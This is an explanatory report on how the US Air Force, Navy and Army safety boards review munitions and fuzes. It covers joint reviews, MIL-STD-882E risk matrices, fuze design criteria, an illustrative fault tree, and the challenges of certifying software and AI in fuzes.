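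The panel compares a fuze with the safety standards and finds it compliant or non-compliant on each requirement. It can accept a design that departs from the wording of a rule but meets the rule's intent, as the panel interprets it. If the design doesn't meet that intent, the program must identify the hazard, quantify the risk and consider ways to reduce it. An official at the right level must then accept the remaining risk.

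These findings become final only after the panel presents them to the WSESRB in executive session and the board accepts them. The board keeps the authority, but its members probably have little basis for overruling 14 fuze specialists on a technical point.

### Why the Army has several boards

Separate Army boards do much of the work that a single board does in the Navy. For a shoulder-fired rocket, the AFSRB reviews whether the warhead's fuze could arm too soon. In 2005, the Army also had an Ignition System Review Board to review whether the motor could ignite by accident. The Army Weapon System Safety Review Board covers other dangers that involve the rocket as a whole.

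An ignition fault can be as deadly as a fuze fault. The first failure on the Forrestal was a rocket motor that fired accidentally. A board that looked only at fuzes might well have missed that fault.

In his 2024 briefing, Redington distinguishes the fuze boards from other reviewers by the stage of a munition's life they examine. The fuze boards review its safety during production, shipping, storage, handling, loading and launch, until it is a safe distance from the crew. A System Safety Review Board, probably the Army Weapon System Safety Review Board under a shorter name, reviews overall safety, including the danger to friendly troops under a shell's path, the weapon's reliability, and the duds it leaves on the ground.

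Neither Redington nor Janow explains why the Army chose separate boards, but one plausible reason is that the same kinds of fuze problem recur in shells, grenades, mines and missiles. A board that reviews all of them gains experience that no single weapon program could. Reviewers also need to know exactly how a fuze works. Redington warns designers that there can be "no secret sauce", meaning that a contractor cannot withhold part of the mechanism from the board as a trade secret.

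*MIL-STD-1316E*, an older edition of the main fuze design standard, required Army designers to take each new or altered fuze to the AFSRB for certification. Navy designers went to the WSESRB and Air Force designers to the NNMSB, both of which also review whole weapons.

The weapon systems board seems to be the newest of the Army's boards. The Navy's 2005 briefing doesn't list it among the Army's reviews, but a 2014 Department of Defense manual includes it, so the Army probably set it up between those years.

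### The Army's fuze board

The AFSRB has a chairman, an executive secretary, seven voting members from different Army commands and 13 expert advisers. The Army Fuze Management Office at Picatinny Arsenal, New Jersey, manages the board and provides its chairman. According to Janow, the commanding general of Army Materiel Command issued the board's charter in 1995.

The board has more advisers than voting members because fuzes involve many kinds of engineering. Janow's chart of the board's personnel in 2011 included experts in software safety, electronic design, explosives, human factors, bomb disposal and ordnance testing. According to Barth, electronics and software have since replaced most of the mechanical parts, and some fuzes now use artificial intelligence to detect targets.

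The board also depends heavily on long experience. Homesh Lalbahadur, its chairman when Barth wrote in March 2026, joined Picatinny in 1984 and investigated malfunctions in Army fuzes. He became the board's executive secretary in 2001 and its chairman in 2016, and he hoped to retire during 2026. He had thus spent 25 years in the board's two central jobs, while the Air Force asks its board members to serve for at least three years. Someone with that experience can recognise a bad idea from the 1990s when a contractor proposes it again, but the board may lose much of its knowledge when he retires.

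The board reviews the fuzes of all the Army's non-nuclear shells, missiles, rockets, grenades, mines, pyrotechnics, mine-clearing devices and unmanned munitions. It also reviews modifications that affect a fuze's safety, fuzes that the Army adapts from another service or a foreign force, and munitions that soldiers place by hand. Its chairman can call in any other item for review. For non-lethal weapons, a safety office decides whether the hazard justifies a review.

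Since 2008, members of the Navy and Air Force boards have been able to join the AFSRB's reviews of Army fuzes. This makes it easier for another service to adopt a fuze later, because its reviewers already know the design. Barth writes that the AFSRB's approval often determines whether a foreign partner, such as a NATO member, will use a new Army fuze.

### From certificate to release

A program's Army sponsor sends the fuze board's members papers to read before each quarterly review, and then briefs them. The board's minutes contain its appraisal of the fuze, guidance to the designers and a list of actions. Many of these reviews don't lead to a certificate, because a program can come for guidance while its design is still changing.

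The AFSRB issues three certificates, each tied to a step in the program:

| Certificate | When the board issues it | Mandatory? |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | When a test agency or the project team asks for one | No |
| Interim | Before type classification, to allow initial production | Yes |
| Final | Before materiel release, to allow fielding | Yes |

Type classification is the Army's formal decision that an item is acceptable for its intended use. Materiel release is the Army's permission to issue the item to units. The Department of the Army's regulation *Type Classification, Materiel Release, Fielding, and Transfer* (2013) covers both steps.

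If the fuze board is not satisfied, the milestone decision authority decides whether to send the fuze back for more work or go ahead without the certificate.

The board's approval therefore goes into the package for the Army's milestone decision, and the final certificate supports the later release. By then, other safety findings are also coming in. The Department of the Army's *DA PAM 700–142* (2010) gives the safety office its own part in the release process, alongside the staff who check whether the Army can maintain and supply the equipment.

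According to the Ordnance Safety & Security Activity, the Materiel Release Board's final check in 2005 covered whether any safety hazards were unresolved and whether the system met its approved requirements. The Army thus needs someone to combine the separate findings at the end, which is largely the WSESRB's job in the Navy. A hazard between two parts, such as a launcher that shakes an otherwise safe fuze too hard, is easier to miss when different people review each part. The weapon systems board presumably exists partly to catch such hazards.

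### Weapons that more than one service uses

In September 1994 the carrier USS Dwight D. Eisenhower took aboard 53 Army helicopters with their munitions. The ship had to shut down some bow antennas until all the Cobra attack helicopters had left. It could not accept the Army's thermite grenades because there were too many for the locker from which a crew can throw dangerous items overboard. The Army's ammunition also came in wooden boxes on wooden pallets, which would feed a fire.

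In late 2001, when USS Kitty Hawk carried Army special forces for the war in Afghanistan, the ship had to restrict its radio and radar transmissions whenever crews handled the soldiers' ordnance, which reduced its ability to communicate and to detect and track other craft. The Navy also granted a waiver for munitions without thermal protection, a serious concession on a carrier because fire had set off bombs aboard the Forrestal.

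The Ordnance Safety & Security Activity used both cases in 2005 to show why separate reviews were no longer enough. The munitions may have been acceptable on an Army base. Between 1998 and 2003, the Department of Defense spent $22 million on a program to fit Army and other helicopters into shipboard operations, which included work on ordnance. Another $1 million went to a project that focused mainly on loading rockets on Army helicopters at sea. Reviewers could have dealt with at least some of these problems more cheaply while the weapons were still being designed.

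A working group recommended that the services include safety in the requirements documents for new weapons. It also proposed a technical panel, with a rotating chair and experts from the existing boards, to advise the Joint Staff on those documents. The group wanted safety considered before design began, and it saw the task as managing risk rather than checking compliance.

The services later began cooperating on the reviews themselves. Department of Defense officials credit US Special Operations Command, whose troops often work from other services' ships and aircraft, with co-sponsoring the effort. The department set out the policy in Instruction 5000.69 in November 2011 and reissued it in August 2023. The manual with the detailed procedure dates from July 2014 and was last changed in October 2018, before the instruction was reissued.

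### When a joint review is necessary, and who leads it

The Department of Defense requires a joint review before fielding any weapon that two or more of its components will use. Its definition of a joint weapon also includes weapons that two or more services only handle, transport or store, so an Army rocket carried on a Navy ship can qualify even if the Navy never fires it.

Changes to a shared weapon also need a joint review if they might affect its safety. The boards then examine the changed parts, anything else whose safety the change affects, and the consequences for the weapon as a whole. A program manager can also request a joint review, and the lead service's board can invite another service when a weapon raises special storage or transport problems.

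The service that leads the purchase also leads the review. Each service has a safety review coordinator. After consulting the boards, the lead service's coordinator decides whether a joint review is needed and what form it should take. If the coordinator finds the weapon is not really joint, the service reviews it alone. The coordinator then arranges the meeting, distributes the papers, drafts the findings and follows up on unfinished work. A safety lead from the program office handles the program's side.

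Four boards can take part in a joint review: the WSESRB, the NNMSB, the Army Weapon System Safety Review Board and an Air Force board for directed-energy weapons. The AFSRB is not one of them, but its members contribute through a joint meeting of the services' fuze and ignition reviewers, which reports to the main boards. A similar meeting covers software. The lead coordinator decides whether either meeting is necessary. The joint system thus follows the Navy's model, in which specialists examine the details for a board that judges the whole weapon.

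### How several boards reach one set of findings

The process begins when the program manager writes to the chair of the lead service's board. At least 45 days before the review, the program submits its safety data package, which the Department of Defense's *DoD Safety Data Package Preparation Guide* describes as the boards' primary tool for evaluating a weapon. The program sends its slides two weeks before the meeting.

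The chairs of the boards preside together, in person, by video or by telephone, and the program has about two hours to present its case. The coordinator provides draft findings the same day. The other services' coordinators then check the text, and the chairs jointly sign the final version. The boards can handle a simpler case entirely by correspondence, with signed findings due within 45 days of receiving the package.

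The joint review runs together with each service's own review and is not an additional stage. The program manager receives one letter with a single set of findings and the boards' reasons for them. The department also wants to preserve each board's integrity, so the letter records any position that only one service holds.

### When the boards disagree

Disagreements can arise before there is anything to review, because one service's safety criteria may contradict another's. The lead coordinator then asks the members of the boards concerned to work out a solution. If they cannot, the program manager may request a meeting of the chairs. Conflicts over whether a program has done enough to close a finding go to the chairs more directly.

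If the chairs of the boards still disagree, each one describes the risk and any resulting limits on the weapon's use. The program manager takes the dispute to the officials who can accept risk in the acquisition organisations of the affected services. The manual does not provide for a vote among the boards or give any chair a casting vote.

Suppose the Air Force leads the purchase of a new missile that Navy fighters will also carry. The Navy's reviewers find that the warhead would explode too soon in a magazine fire, but the Air Force, which stores its missiles in bunkers on land, sees no need for an expensive redesign. If talks between the board chairs fail, a Navy acquisition official may accept the risk with restrictions, perhaps requiring ships to carry only a few missiles and keep them away from other explosives. The program manager must record those restrictions and send copies to the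 boards. The Air Force could still use the missile from its own bases without the restrictions.

This arrangement protects each service from being outvoted about dangers on its own ships or aircraft. It also means that officials whose main job is buying weapons decide the hardest safety disputes, after the boards' chairs have described the danger.

### The three services compared

The clearest difference is in who signs at the end, where the Department of the Air Force brings in a general above the board.

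| | One board or several? | Who chairs? | Who signs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force and Space Force | One main board, the NNMSB, and another for directed-energy weapons | The Air Force Safety Center chairs the NNMSB | The Chief of Safety, for complex munitions |
| Navy and Marine Corps | One board, the WSESRB, with panels for fuzes and software | The Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity | The board issues findings, and acquisition officials sign for residual risk |
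| Army | Several, including the AFSRB and a board for whole weapons | The Army Fuze Management Office chairs the AFSRB | The AFSRB certifies the fuze, and the Army decides on release separately |
| Shared weapons | The boards of the services concerned, meeting together | The boards' chairs, jointly | All the chairs, on one set of findings |

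## What evidence must a program bring, and how are software and AI judged?

Every board judges a weapon mainly from documents. For a joint review, the program office assembles a safety data package, and the program manager is supposed to agree with it before the boards see it. The Department of Defense's *Preparation Guide for the Joint Services Weapon Safety Review Safety Data Package* (2014), which boards from all three services wrote with a Pentagon engineering office, sets out the package's contents. The Air Force's full study has a similar outline, but the engineers at Eglin usually write it.

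### What goes into the package

The program first has to describe the design, using hardware representative of what the factory will produce, and identify every part that stores energy, such as explosives, batteries and pressure vessels. It then describes each step the weapon goes through from storage to target, so that a reviewer can check what is keeping the warhead from going off at any step. For a missile, this account might start with programming on the ground and end at impact.

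The program also lists the conditions the weapon will meet, including heat, humidity, salt fog, sand, altitude and water pressure. Under the guide, programs should also consider fungi, insects and animals. A wasp's nest, for example, could block an air inlet that a fuze relies on to sense its speed.

The guide then names a dozen hazard analyses and reports that a program might produce, from a first list of hazards to studies of maintenance work and health effects. Engineers use several techniques to find the hazards. In a failure modes analysis, they take each part in turn and work out what would happen if it broke, which is the opposite direction from a fault tree. A bent pin analysis covers the case where a connector pin bends and touches its neighbour, perhaps sending current where it should not go.

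An Air Force study must explain how the design or procedures control each hazard, and whether anyone still needs to accept a risk. It also states its assumptions and the limits beyond which its conclusions may not hold. The study has to cover all significant credible hazards, but people can disagree about which hazards are credible. In November 2025, a Department of the Air Force memorandum made "inadvertent warhead detonation" a mandatory subject of analysis for every munition the board reviews. While that rule remains in force, a program cannot omit the hazard on the grounds that its engineers consider it far-fetched. The department attributed the memorandum's changes to recent lessons learned, without naming any incidents.

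The test section gives the method, the number of items tested, their configuration and any anomalies. The joint guide includes an example for an invented missile, the "Advanced Hell Freeze Over". In the example, testers put two complete missiles with inert warheads in a fuel fire. One rocket motor burst and stayed in the fire pit, while the other took off vertically and landed 1,000 feet away. A reviewer who knew about the Forrestal would want to discuss the second result. Other tests expose munitions to slow heating, radio transmissions and the shock of an explosion near a ship. The Air Force board's approved standards include a test for static electricity from a person's body and from a helicopter, which can build up a large charge in flight.

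In the package, the program also explains how crews will store and move the weapon, what protective equipment they need, and how far other people and buildings must be from it. The package includes a plan for disposing of the weapon at the end of its life, and bomb disposal specialists assess whether they could deal with a dud. The disposal plan and the specialists' assessment are two of 27 kinds of outside approval or assessment that the guide lists as possible requirements. Others cover batteries, lasers, flight clearance and carriage on submarines. The lead service's coordinator works out which ones a given weapon needs.

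### How severity and probability produce a risk level

The boards use MIL-STD-882, the Pentagon's general standard for system safety, to compare hazards as different as one that might burn one technician and another that might sink a ship. The current edition is MIL-STD-882E with Change 1, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), whose main text dates from May 2012. In a briefing titled *MIL-STD-882E*, the Pentagon engineers DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported that the change dealt with harm to civilians and that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard. The group could recommend a new edition, 882F, or propose replacing the standard with a civilian one, but no successor appears to be public.

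Gill (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, a briefing for defense engineers, breaks the process into eight steps, which run from documenting the approach to managing risk throughout the system's life. The third step is assessing the risk, and it starts with the worst credible result of a mishap. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* had four grades of severity in its 2012 text:

| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss |
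|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | An injury that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | An injury that costs no working days | Less than $100,000 |

Either kind of harm is enough to put a mishap in a grade, and the standard has a parallel scale for environmental damage. The engineers then estimate how likely the mishap is during the life of one item. The grade and the likelihood together give one of four risk levels. The numbers in the first column are the examples in the standard's appendix, and a program may define its own if it explains them.

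| Probability over an item's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (less than 1 in 1,000,000) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

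A sixth probability level, "eliminated", covers hazards that can no longer occur. Without it, a hazard that could kill someone could never be rated below medium risk, however unlikely it became. The risk level determines how senior an official must be to accept the risk, so programs have a reason to argue for a lower level.

Most of that argument is about probability, because nobody disputes that an exploding bomb can kill. The probability bands are very wide. Chances of one in 2,000 and one in 900,000 both count as remote, although the first is 450 times the second. But near a boundary, a small change in an estimate can move a hazard to another level. It therefore matters who sets the probability, and in the Air Force the board has kept that power for hazards in the munition itself.

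### How the fuze standard narrows the question

MIL-STD-1316, the fuze design standard, gives designers more guidance on how to build a fuze than a risk matrix, which only grades hazards. *Joint Standardization Board Fuze / Initiation Systems* (Ostar-Exel and Picinic, 2026), a briefing from the Army's fuze office, lists Revision F of August 2017 as the latest published edition. Work on Revision G has started.

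According to Redington, fuzes up to the First World War mostly relied on a single safety mechanism, and their warheads were prone to going off unintentionally. By the Second World War, designers had to make arming depend on two independent physical conditions. An artillery shell, for example, accelerates violently in the barrel and then spins rapidly. A shell that falls off a truck may get a sharp jolt but will not spin thousands of times a minute.

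*New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* (Janow, 2012) presented the draft of the standard's current edition to industry when Janow chaired the Army's fuze board. Under that draft, a fuze had to have at least two independent safety features, designed to minimise the chance that one cause would defeat both. The fuze could arm only after sensing a sequence of conditions that occur during and after launch. Its arming controls could serve no other function and had to be isolated from the rest of the munition where technically possible. Any part that could not be isolated, including software, counted as part of the fuze for review and had to meet the same standard.

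Electronic fuzes have no moving barrier between the detonator and the main charge, so the draft had extra rules for them. It required at least three breaks in the path of the firing energy. At least one had to be static, like a switch that stays closed, and at least one dynamic, which generally means that a changing signal has to keep driving it. A wire stuck at full voltage might close the static switch but could not operate the dynamic one. The draft also required at least two separate logic devices, so that one faulty chip could not close all the breaks.

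The standard adds numerical limits. Redington's 2024 briefing gives these for launched munitions, where "functioning" means that the fuze sets off its explosive:

| Stage | Highest acceptable chance of arming | Highest acceptable chance of functioning |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before leaving the launch tube | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before reaching a safe distance | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

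Redington told designers that the main purpose of the calculation is to demonstrate that no single failure can defeat the design. The estimate should reflect the design and give little credit for careful factory inspection. Under this approach, a fuze that is safe only because inspectors catch every bad part is poorly designed.

These criteria let reviewers go through a table of requirements and ask for evidence on each. Without them, each meeting could turn into a debate about how safe a fuze ought to be, and the program's schedule could influence the answer. Designers also know the requirements before they start designing. The Air Force allows a deviation from a mandatory design requirement only if the alternative meets the intent of the standard, the board recommends it, and the Safety Center's weapons safety division approves it.

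The criteria come from a working group of fuze engineers from the three services, which has operated for more than 50 years. The Army Fuze Management Office, which also runs the Army's fuze board, chairs the group. It often consults manufacturers, and the boards comment on final drafts. The group works slowly; Janow presented his draft in May 2012, more than five years before Revision F came out.

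### A fault tree with invented numbers

Suppose the fuze of the invented glide bomb has two locks. One should open only when the bomb leaves the aircraft, and the other only in a fast airstream. The fuze arms when both are open. The accident at the top of the tree is "the fuze arms before release".

Each lock has a one-in-1,000 chance of opening when it should not, at some point before release. Because both must fail, the two branches meet at what engineers call an AND gate, where they multiply the probabilities:

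0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or one in a million

This just meets the limit. If either of two failures alone could cause the accident, the branches would meet at an OR gate. The engineers would then add the two probabilities and subtract the chance that both happen, to avoid counting it twice.

The multiplication is valid only if the locks fail independently. Janow's draft defined a common cause failure as one cause that makes two or more components fail, with heating as its example. Suppose that 5% of each lock's failures come from such a shared cause, perhaps a damaged circuit board that holds the electronics for both. The chance that the shared cause opens both locks is:

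0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005

The other 95% of failures are still independent, so the chance that they happen to coincide is:

0.00095 × 0.00095 = about 0.0000009

Together these come to about 0.0000509, or one in 19,600. The fuze is now about 51 times more likely to arm early, even though each lock is as reliable as before. In a stock of 100,000 bombs, the expected number of fuzes that arm early rises from 0.1 to about five. If early arming could kill someone, and the engineers conservatively treat it as the mishap itself, the hazard is now well inside the "remote" band and the risk is serious.

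Even if each lock failed only once in 10,000, with 5% of the failures still shared, the total would be about five in a million, or five times the limit. Adding a third lock that works on a different principle and fails once in 1,000 would bring the original design down to about one in 20 million, provided the shared cause could not affect it. Moving the second lock's electronics to a separate board might be cheaper. The original two-lock design has no margin for any shared cause.

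On the Forrestal, a single surge bypassed four of the six barriers between the pilot and the rocket. Multiplying six small failure probabilities would have given a reassuring estimate that bore little relation to the real danger.

The failure rates in a fault tree come from handbooks, software, historical records and conservative engineering judgment, so reviewers need to examine the tree's assumptions at least as closely as its result. Redington thinks a tree that depends on probabilities below one in a trillion misses the point. He also warned that safety-critical systems fail in ways nobody imagined, mostly through human factors. In one of his examples, certified components failed because somebody had marked them "pass".

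No single document yet explains how to build these trees for fuzes, though the working group was still preparing one in August 2026. Reviewers can check part of the analysis with physical tests. Janow's draft required "subverted safety" testing, in which engineers defeat a safety feature and see whether the rest of the fuze stays safe.

Using two locks also makes testing more practical. To show with 95% confidence that a lock fails less than once in 1,000 trials, an engineer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. Showing a failure rate below one in a million for the whole fuze would take about three million. Two sets of 3,000 tests are expensive but conceivable, and they can support the one-in-a-million figure only if the locks fail independently.

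### Why software gets a different test

Software does not wear out like a spring, which weakens with age, and engineers can measure how often springs from one factory break. A coding mistake has no effect until certain conditions arise, and then it causes the same failure every time they recur. Every copy of the program contains the same mistake, so running it on two processors does not provide two independent safeguards. A new version can introduce new mistakes, which makes the old version's test record less useful.

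Under MIL-STD-882E, engineers therefore look beyond the probability of a software failure and ask how much control the software has and how bad the result of a failure could be. The answers give a criticality index from 1 to 5, which determines how rigorously the developers must analyse and test the code. Another briefing on the standard, Smith's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), describes the section on software's contribution to risk as part of the mandatory process.

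| How much control the software has | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: it controls dangerous hardware, and nothing can step in to prevent a mishap | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous: an independent safeguard or an operator has time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant: someone or something else must complete the command, or independent backups exist | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
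| Influential: it gives people information for their decisions | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, developers must analyse the requirements, architecture, detailed design and code, and then do in-depth safety testing. At index 2 they can skip the analysis of the code, and at index 3 they can also skip that of the detailed design. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing. Software at index 5 needs no special work once safety engineers agree that it cannot affect safety. If a program leaves out the required work, the software counts as a high risk at index 1, serious at index 2, medium at index 3 and low at index 4.

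In the glide bomb, software that could fire the detonator by itself, too quickly for anyone to react, would have an index of 1. Software that showed the fuze's temperature to a technician might have an index of 3, since the technician would still make the decision. The designers can reduce the work and make the bomb safer by giving the software less control, for instance by adding a mechanical lock that no command can open.

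The rigor levels show that people looked for mistakes in proportion to the danger, but they do not prove that software is safe, because a careful team can still miss a mistake. The Army's fuze board is even more pessimistic, and its guidance assigns software and microprocessor logic a failure probability of about 100% in the fault tree.

That assumption can simplify the review. Suppose software sends the firing signal in the glide bomb, but the signal cannot reach the explosive unless both hardware locks are open. The engineers assume that the software will send the signal at the worst moment, so they multiply the locks' one-in-a-million probability by a probability of one. The design still meets the limit, so nobody has to trace every path through the code for this hazard. Redington calls a software-controlled trigger a perfect example of where this works.

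If software operates one of the two locks, however, the probability of early arming under the same assumption rises to one in 1,000, a thousand times the limit. The designers then need another hardware lock or strong evidence about the software. Janow's draft required detailed analysis and testing of any software that directly controls a safety feature, following the NATO guide AOP-52. The Air Force board has approved the 2016 edition of that guide. The reviewers also want to know which version of the software the program is presenting, because the evidence may not apply to the next one.

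### How the boards treat AI in weapons

Homesh Lalbahadur, the chairman of the Army's fuze board, said in March 2026 that the spread of software in fuzes, including AI for detecting targets, makes it a constant challenge for reviewers to keep their knowledge current. This is Barth's paraphrase, and the profile does not explain how the board reviews this software.

The existing criteria suggest an answer, because a fuze normally detects its target after it has armed. Suppose the glide bomb's fuze uses a neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples) to determine when the bomb is close enough to a vehicle to explode. Reviewers could assume that the network will falsely detect a vehicle everywhere, including in the bomb depot. If two hardware locks still keep the explosive safe until the bomb is well clear of the aircraft, the fuze can meet the limits for arming and functioning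 before release, and the board would not need to know how often the network is wrong.

If the same network mistook a school bus for an armoured vehicle after the bomb had armed, the failure would fall largely outside the fuze criteria. Similarly, the Air Force board has authority over a munition's guidance and control mechanisms only until the munition has safely separated from its launcher. Operational testers, military lawyers and the senior review of autonomous weapons deal more directly with what a weapon attacks. A safety certificate for a munition with AI in it is therefore weak evidence that the AI chooses targets well.

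AI that helps decide when a weapon arms would be much harder to approve. Janow's draft required arming to follow from physical conditions of launch. A lock that only a fast airstream can open responds directly to such a condition, whereas a neural network infers that the bomb has probably been released. A designer could perhaps persuade a board to accept the network as an extra safeguard on top of two conventional locks, but replacing one of those locks with it would require evidence that is rarely available for software.

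MIL-STD-882 includes AI in its general hazard process. According to AcqNotes, a reference site on defense purchasing, the current edition requires programs to assess the hazards, controls and risks of AI, autonomy, unmanned systems and autonomous weapons. But the standard appears to have no specific method for assessing machine learning, and its software rules fit machine learning badly. At index 1, engineers have to analyse the code. A neural network's code is mostly routine arithmetic, and its behaviour depends on millions of numbers learned from data, so reading the code tells an engineer little about how the network will behave in conditions such as fog.

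On a strict reading, a program that could not complete the required analysis at index 1 would have to report a high risk. It could avoid this by limiting what the network controls, an approach the fuze criteria also favour. Boards might instead accept other evidence, such as the quality of the training data or tests in unusual conditions, but none appears to have published a pass mark for it.

Some of the services' safety engineers are working on the problem. Mutuel's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (2024) described efforts in the Army's aviation and missile command to adapt risk assessment to AI and collect the safety data that certification would need. *DoD Releases Updated Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* announced a guide for unmanned systems that includes an assessment of the state of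 AI. The guide offers program managers principles for management, design and operation, which are useful early in a project but much less exact than a limit of one in a million. The Pentagon's office for digital technology and AI also takes part in the group reviewing MIL-STD-882.

Programs with complex software also face the services' joint software safety panel. Mutuel and Navy and Air Force colleagues offered a half-day tutorial on what the panel expects (*Developing a Software System for the Department of War?*, 2026). Ostar-Exel and Picinic name AI and machine learning, hypersonic weapons, new logic devices and unmanned munitions among the technologies driving changes to the fuze standards, but none of the published or planned standards they list is devoted to AI. The group's manual on using logic devices in safety features dates from February 2012, and its first revision was still in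 progress in August 2026.

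## Can a board stop a weapon?

The safety boards' power to stop a weapon varies by service. They are often described as bodies that must approve a weapon before troops can have it. This is nearly true in the Air Force, although a general has the last word on complex weapons. It is mostly false in the Navy, where a program must go through a review but the board's answer is advice. The Army's fuze board is somewhere in between, because its certificate is officially mandatory but an acquisition official can go ahead without it.

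The phrase "must approve" can refer to four different powers. Recommending means giving advice that someone else may reject. Certifying means issuing a formal finding that a program needs before its weapon can go further. Setting conditions means attaching tasks or limits to an approval, such as a ban on carrying the weapon on one type of aircraft. Accepting residual risk means signing for the danger that remains and going ahead. All the boards recommend and none accepts residual risk, so the services differ mainly in their boards' powers to certify and set conditions.

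| Power | Air Force | Navy | Army (fuzes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend | The board | The board | The board |
| Certify | The Chief of Safety for complex weapons, the board for simpler items | The board concurs or does not concur with a design, and certifies that fuzes meet the standard | The board, though an acquisition official can proceed without its certificate |
| Set conditions | The board, with the chief's approval for complex weapons | The board recommends them | The board assigns actions and can withhold its certificate |
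| Accept residual risk | An official outside the board | Acquisition officials | Acquisition officials |

### What the Air Force board can refuse

The Air Force board's control is strongest over flight tests. A program generally needs the board's approval before it flies an uncertified live munition on an Air Force aircraft. If the board refuses, the executive secretary has to tell the program why, but Instruction 91-205 provides no appeal to a higher official. The board can also approve a test on condition that the program first completes certain tasks, and let the executive secretary issue the final approval once they are done. Few bombs can reach service without flight tests, so a refusal holds up the program until it changes the design or brings better evidence. The board has similar control over simple items such as decoy flares, because its own signed minutes certify them.

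For a complex weapon, the board only recommends. The Chief of Safety can refuse a certificate that the board wanted to grant or certify a munition that it wanted to reject. In principle, the chief could certify a bomb that all 14 commands had voted against. A headquarters office that objects to the board's findings must give its reasons, but the Department of the Air Force does not require the chief to do so. No count of these reversals appears to be public. The chief runs the safety organisation and does not buy weapons, so the decision still rests with a safety official.

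When the board finds a weakness in a design, it specifies conditions for certification. Once the chief approves its recommendations, the offices responsible must carry them out. However, a headquarters office that agrees to a recommended modification only acknowledges that the change would be desirable for safety, without committing to start or fund the work. The board can still withhold final certification until the program completes the task.

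The Air Force can waive even the requirement for certification. The November 2025 memorandum put that requirement in Tier 1 of the service's waiver system, where a rule's tier determines who may waive it. The rule that another service's certificate cannot replace the board's review is in Tier 0, the strictest tier.

### Advice that Navy programs have to hear

Navy sources describe the service's board as advisory. Kratovil, who headed the Navy's weapons and explosives safety office in 1998, wrote that the board had neither the authority nor the intent to impede the normal progress of an acquisition. A 2005 briefing by the Ordnance Safety & Security Activity traced the board's authority partly to an instruction that lets the Chief of Naval Operations set up "system safety advisory boards". *Explosives Safety*, an undated chapter of a Navy training manual, describes the board as making recommendations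 to a systems commander or project manager.

One passage in Kratovil's paper suggests that the board can block production. In his ideal program, the Navy authorises production only after the board's reviews are "successfully completed". But the board's own instruction asks only for an "appropriate" review. The two passages are consistent if the Navy expects a favourable review but does not strictly require one. On that reading, a program manager must go to the board before testing a missile aboard a ship, but can test without the board's concurrence if an official with the authority to accept the risk does so in writing.

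Fuzes are a partial exception, because *MIL-STD-1316E* required Navy designers to seek the board's certification even for an old fuze in a new application. An official can still accept the risk of a fuze that fails certification, so the certificate is closer to a statement of fact than a permission.

These accounts are old, so the board may have gained powers since then.

### A mandatory certificate that the Army can do without

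Janow called the Army's fuze board a "Gatekeeper", but he also told manufacturers that the milestone decision authority, the program manager and the project team were ultimately responsible for safety. The milestone decision authority can let a program proceed without the board's "mandatory" certificates, so "mandatory" seems to mean that a program cannot skip one without asking a senior official to excuse it.

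Withholding a certificate can still hurt a program, because the certificate is tied to funding. A program must have the interim certificate before type classification. Under the Department of the Army's 2015 regulation, since replaced, type classification had to come before the Army spent procurement funds at the full-rate production decision. A program without the certificate would have had to explain why it was missing while requesting its largest sums.

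The Army's 2007 safety regulation required a separate safety release for any test in which soldiers took part. The commander of the Army Test and Evaluation Command signed the release, according to *Safety Verification*, an archived page from the command. The command could therefore keep soldiers out of a weapon's tests even if the fuze board was satisfied with the fuze.

### When a design breaks a standard

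Reviewers sometimes face a design that looks safe but breaks a rule. In the Air Force, both the board and the Safety Center must agree to a deviation, so in the normal process a program manager cannot get one just by offering to accept the risk. The Navy is more flexible, because a program can still seek risk acceptance for a fuze that the Navy's panel finds non-compliant.

The Army's fuze board has accepted at least one kind of design that conflicted with the standards. Designers wanted shells that would burst in the air at a chosen point, to reach an enemy behind cover. Gun crews would probably fire these shells over friendly troops, so the board preferred a fuze that stayed unarmed until it reached the burst point. In the proposed design, a small piston moved the barrier between the detonator and the main charge, breaking a tab that held the barrier in place. Janow acknowledged that, without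 a lock that opens when the shell spins, the design conflicted with two aims of the standards. The tab blocked the barrier but did not lock it, and the piston used energy stored in the shell.

Based on the evidence, the board accepted a weaker second lock in return for more protection for the troops under the shell's path. Testers had removed the fuze's other lock, which opens under the acceleration of firing, and jolted and tumbled the fuze to see whether the tab would hold. Pistons of this type had no history of firing without the correct signal and power. If one did fire early, the acceleration lock would still hold the barrier, so any credible accident would require at least two failures. Janow still asked manufacturers whether there was a better way.

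Janow was less willing to change the standard itself. Under the standard, an electric detonator in a fuze with no moving barrier must not fire at less than 500 volts. He believed the engineers who wrote this rule had simply picked the lowest voltage they could all agree on, but he opposed changing it because the limit would then be "no longer a threshold, but a variable". Unlike an exception for one design, a lower limit would apply to every design.

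### Who signs for the remaining risk

The Navy's 2005 briefing has the clearest public list of who signs. The last column below comes from MIL-STD-882E, the general system safety standard.

| Risk level | Who accepts it in the Navy | Must the users' representative concur? |
|---|---|---|
| High | The assistant secretary for research, development and acquisition | Yes |
| Serious | The program executive officer | Yes |
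| Medium or low | The program manager | No |

The Air Force sets its signatories in a separate instruction on mishap prevention. In joint programs, each service's program manager must get decisions from officials at the appropriate level. The Department of Defense makes the secretaries of the military departments responsible for ensuring that this happens before fielding.

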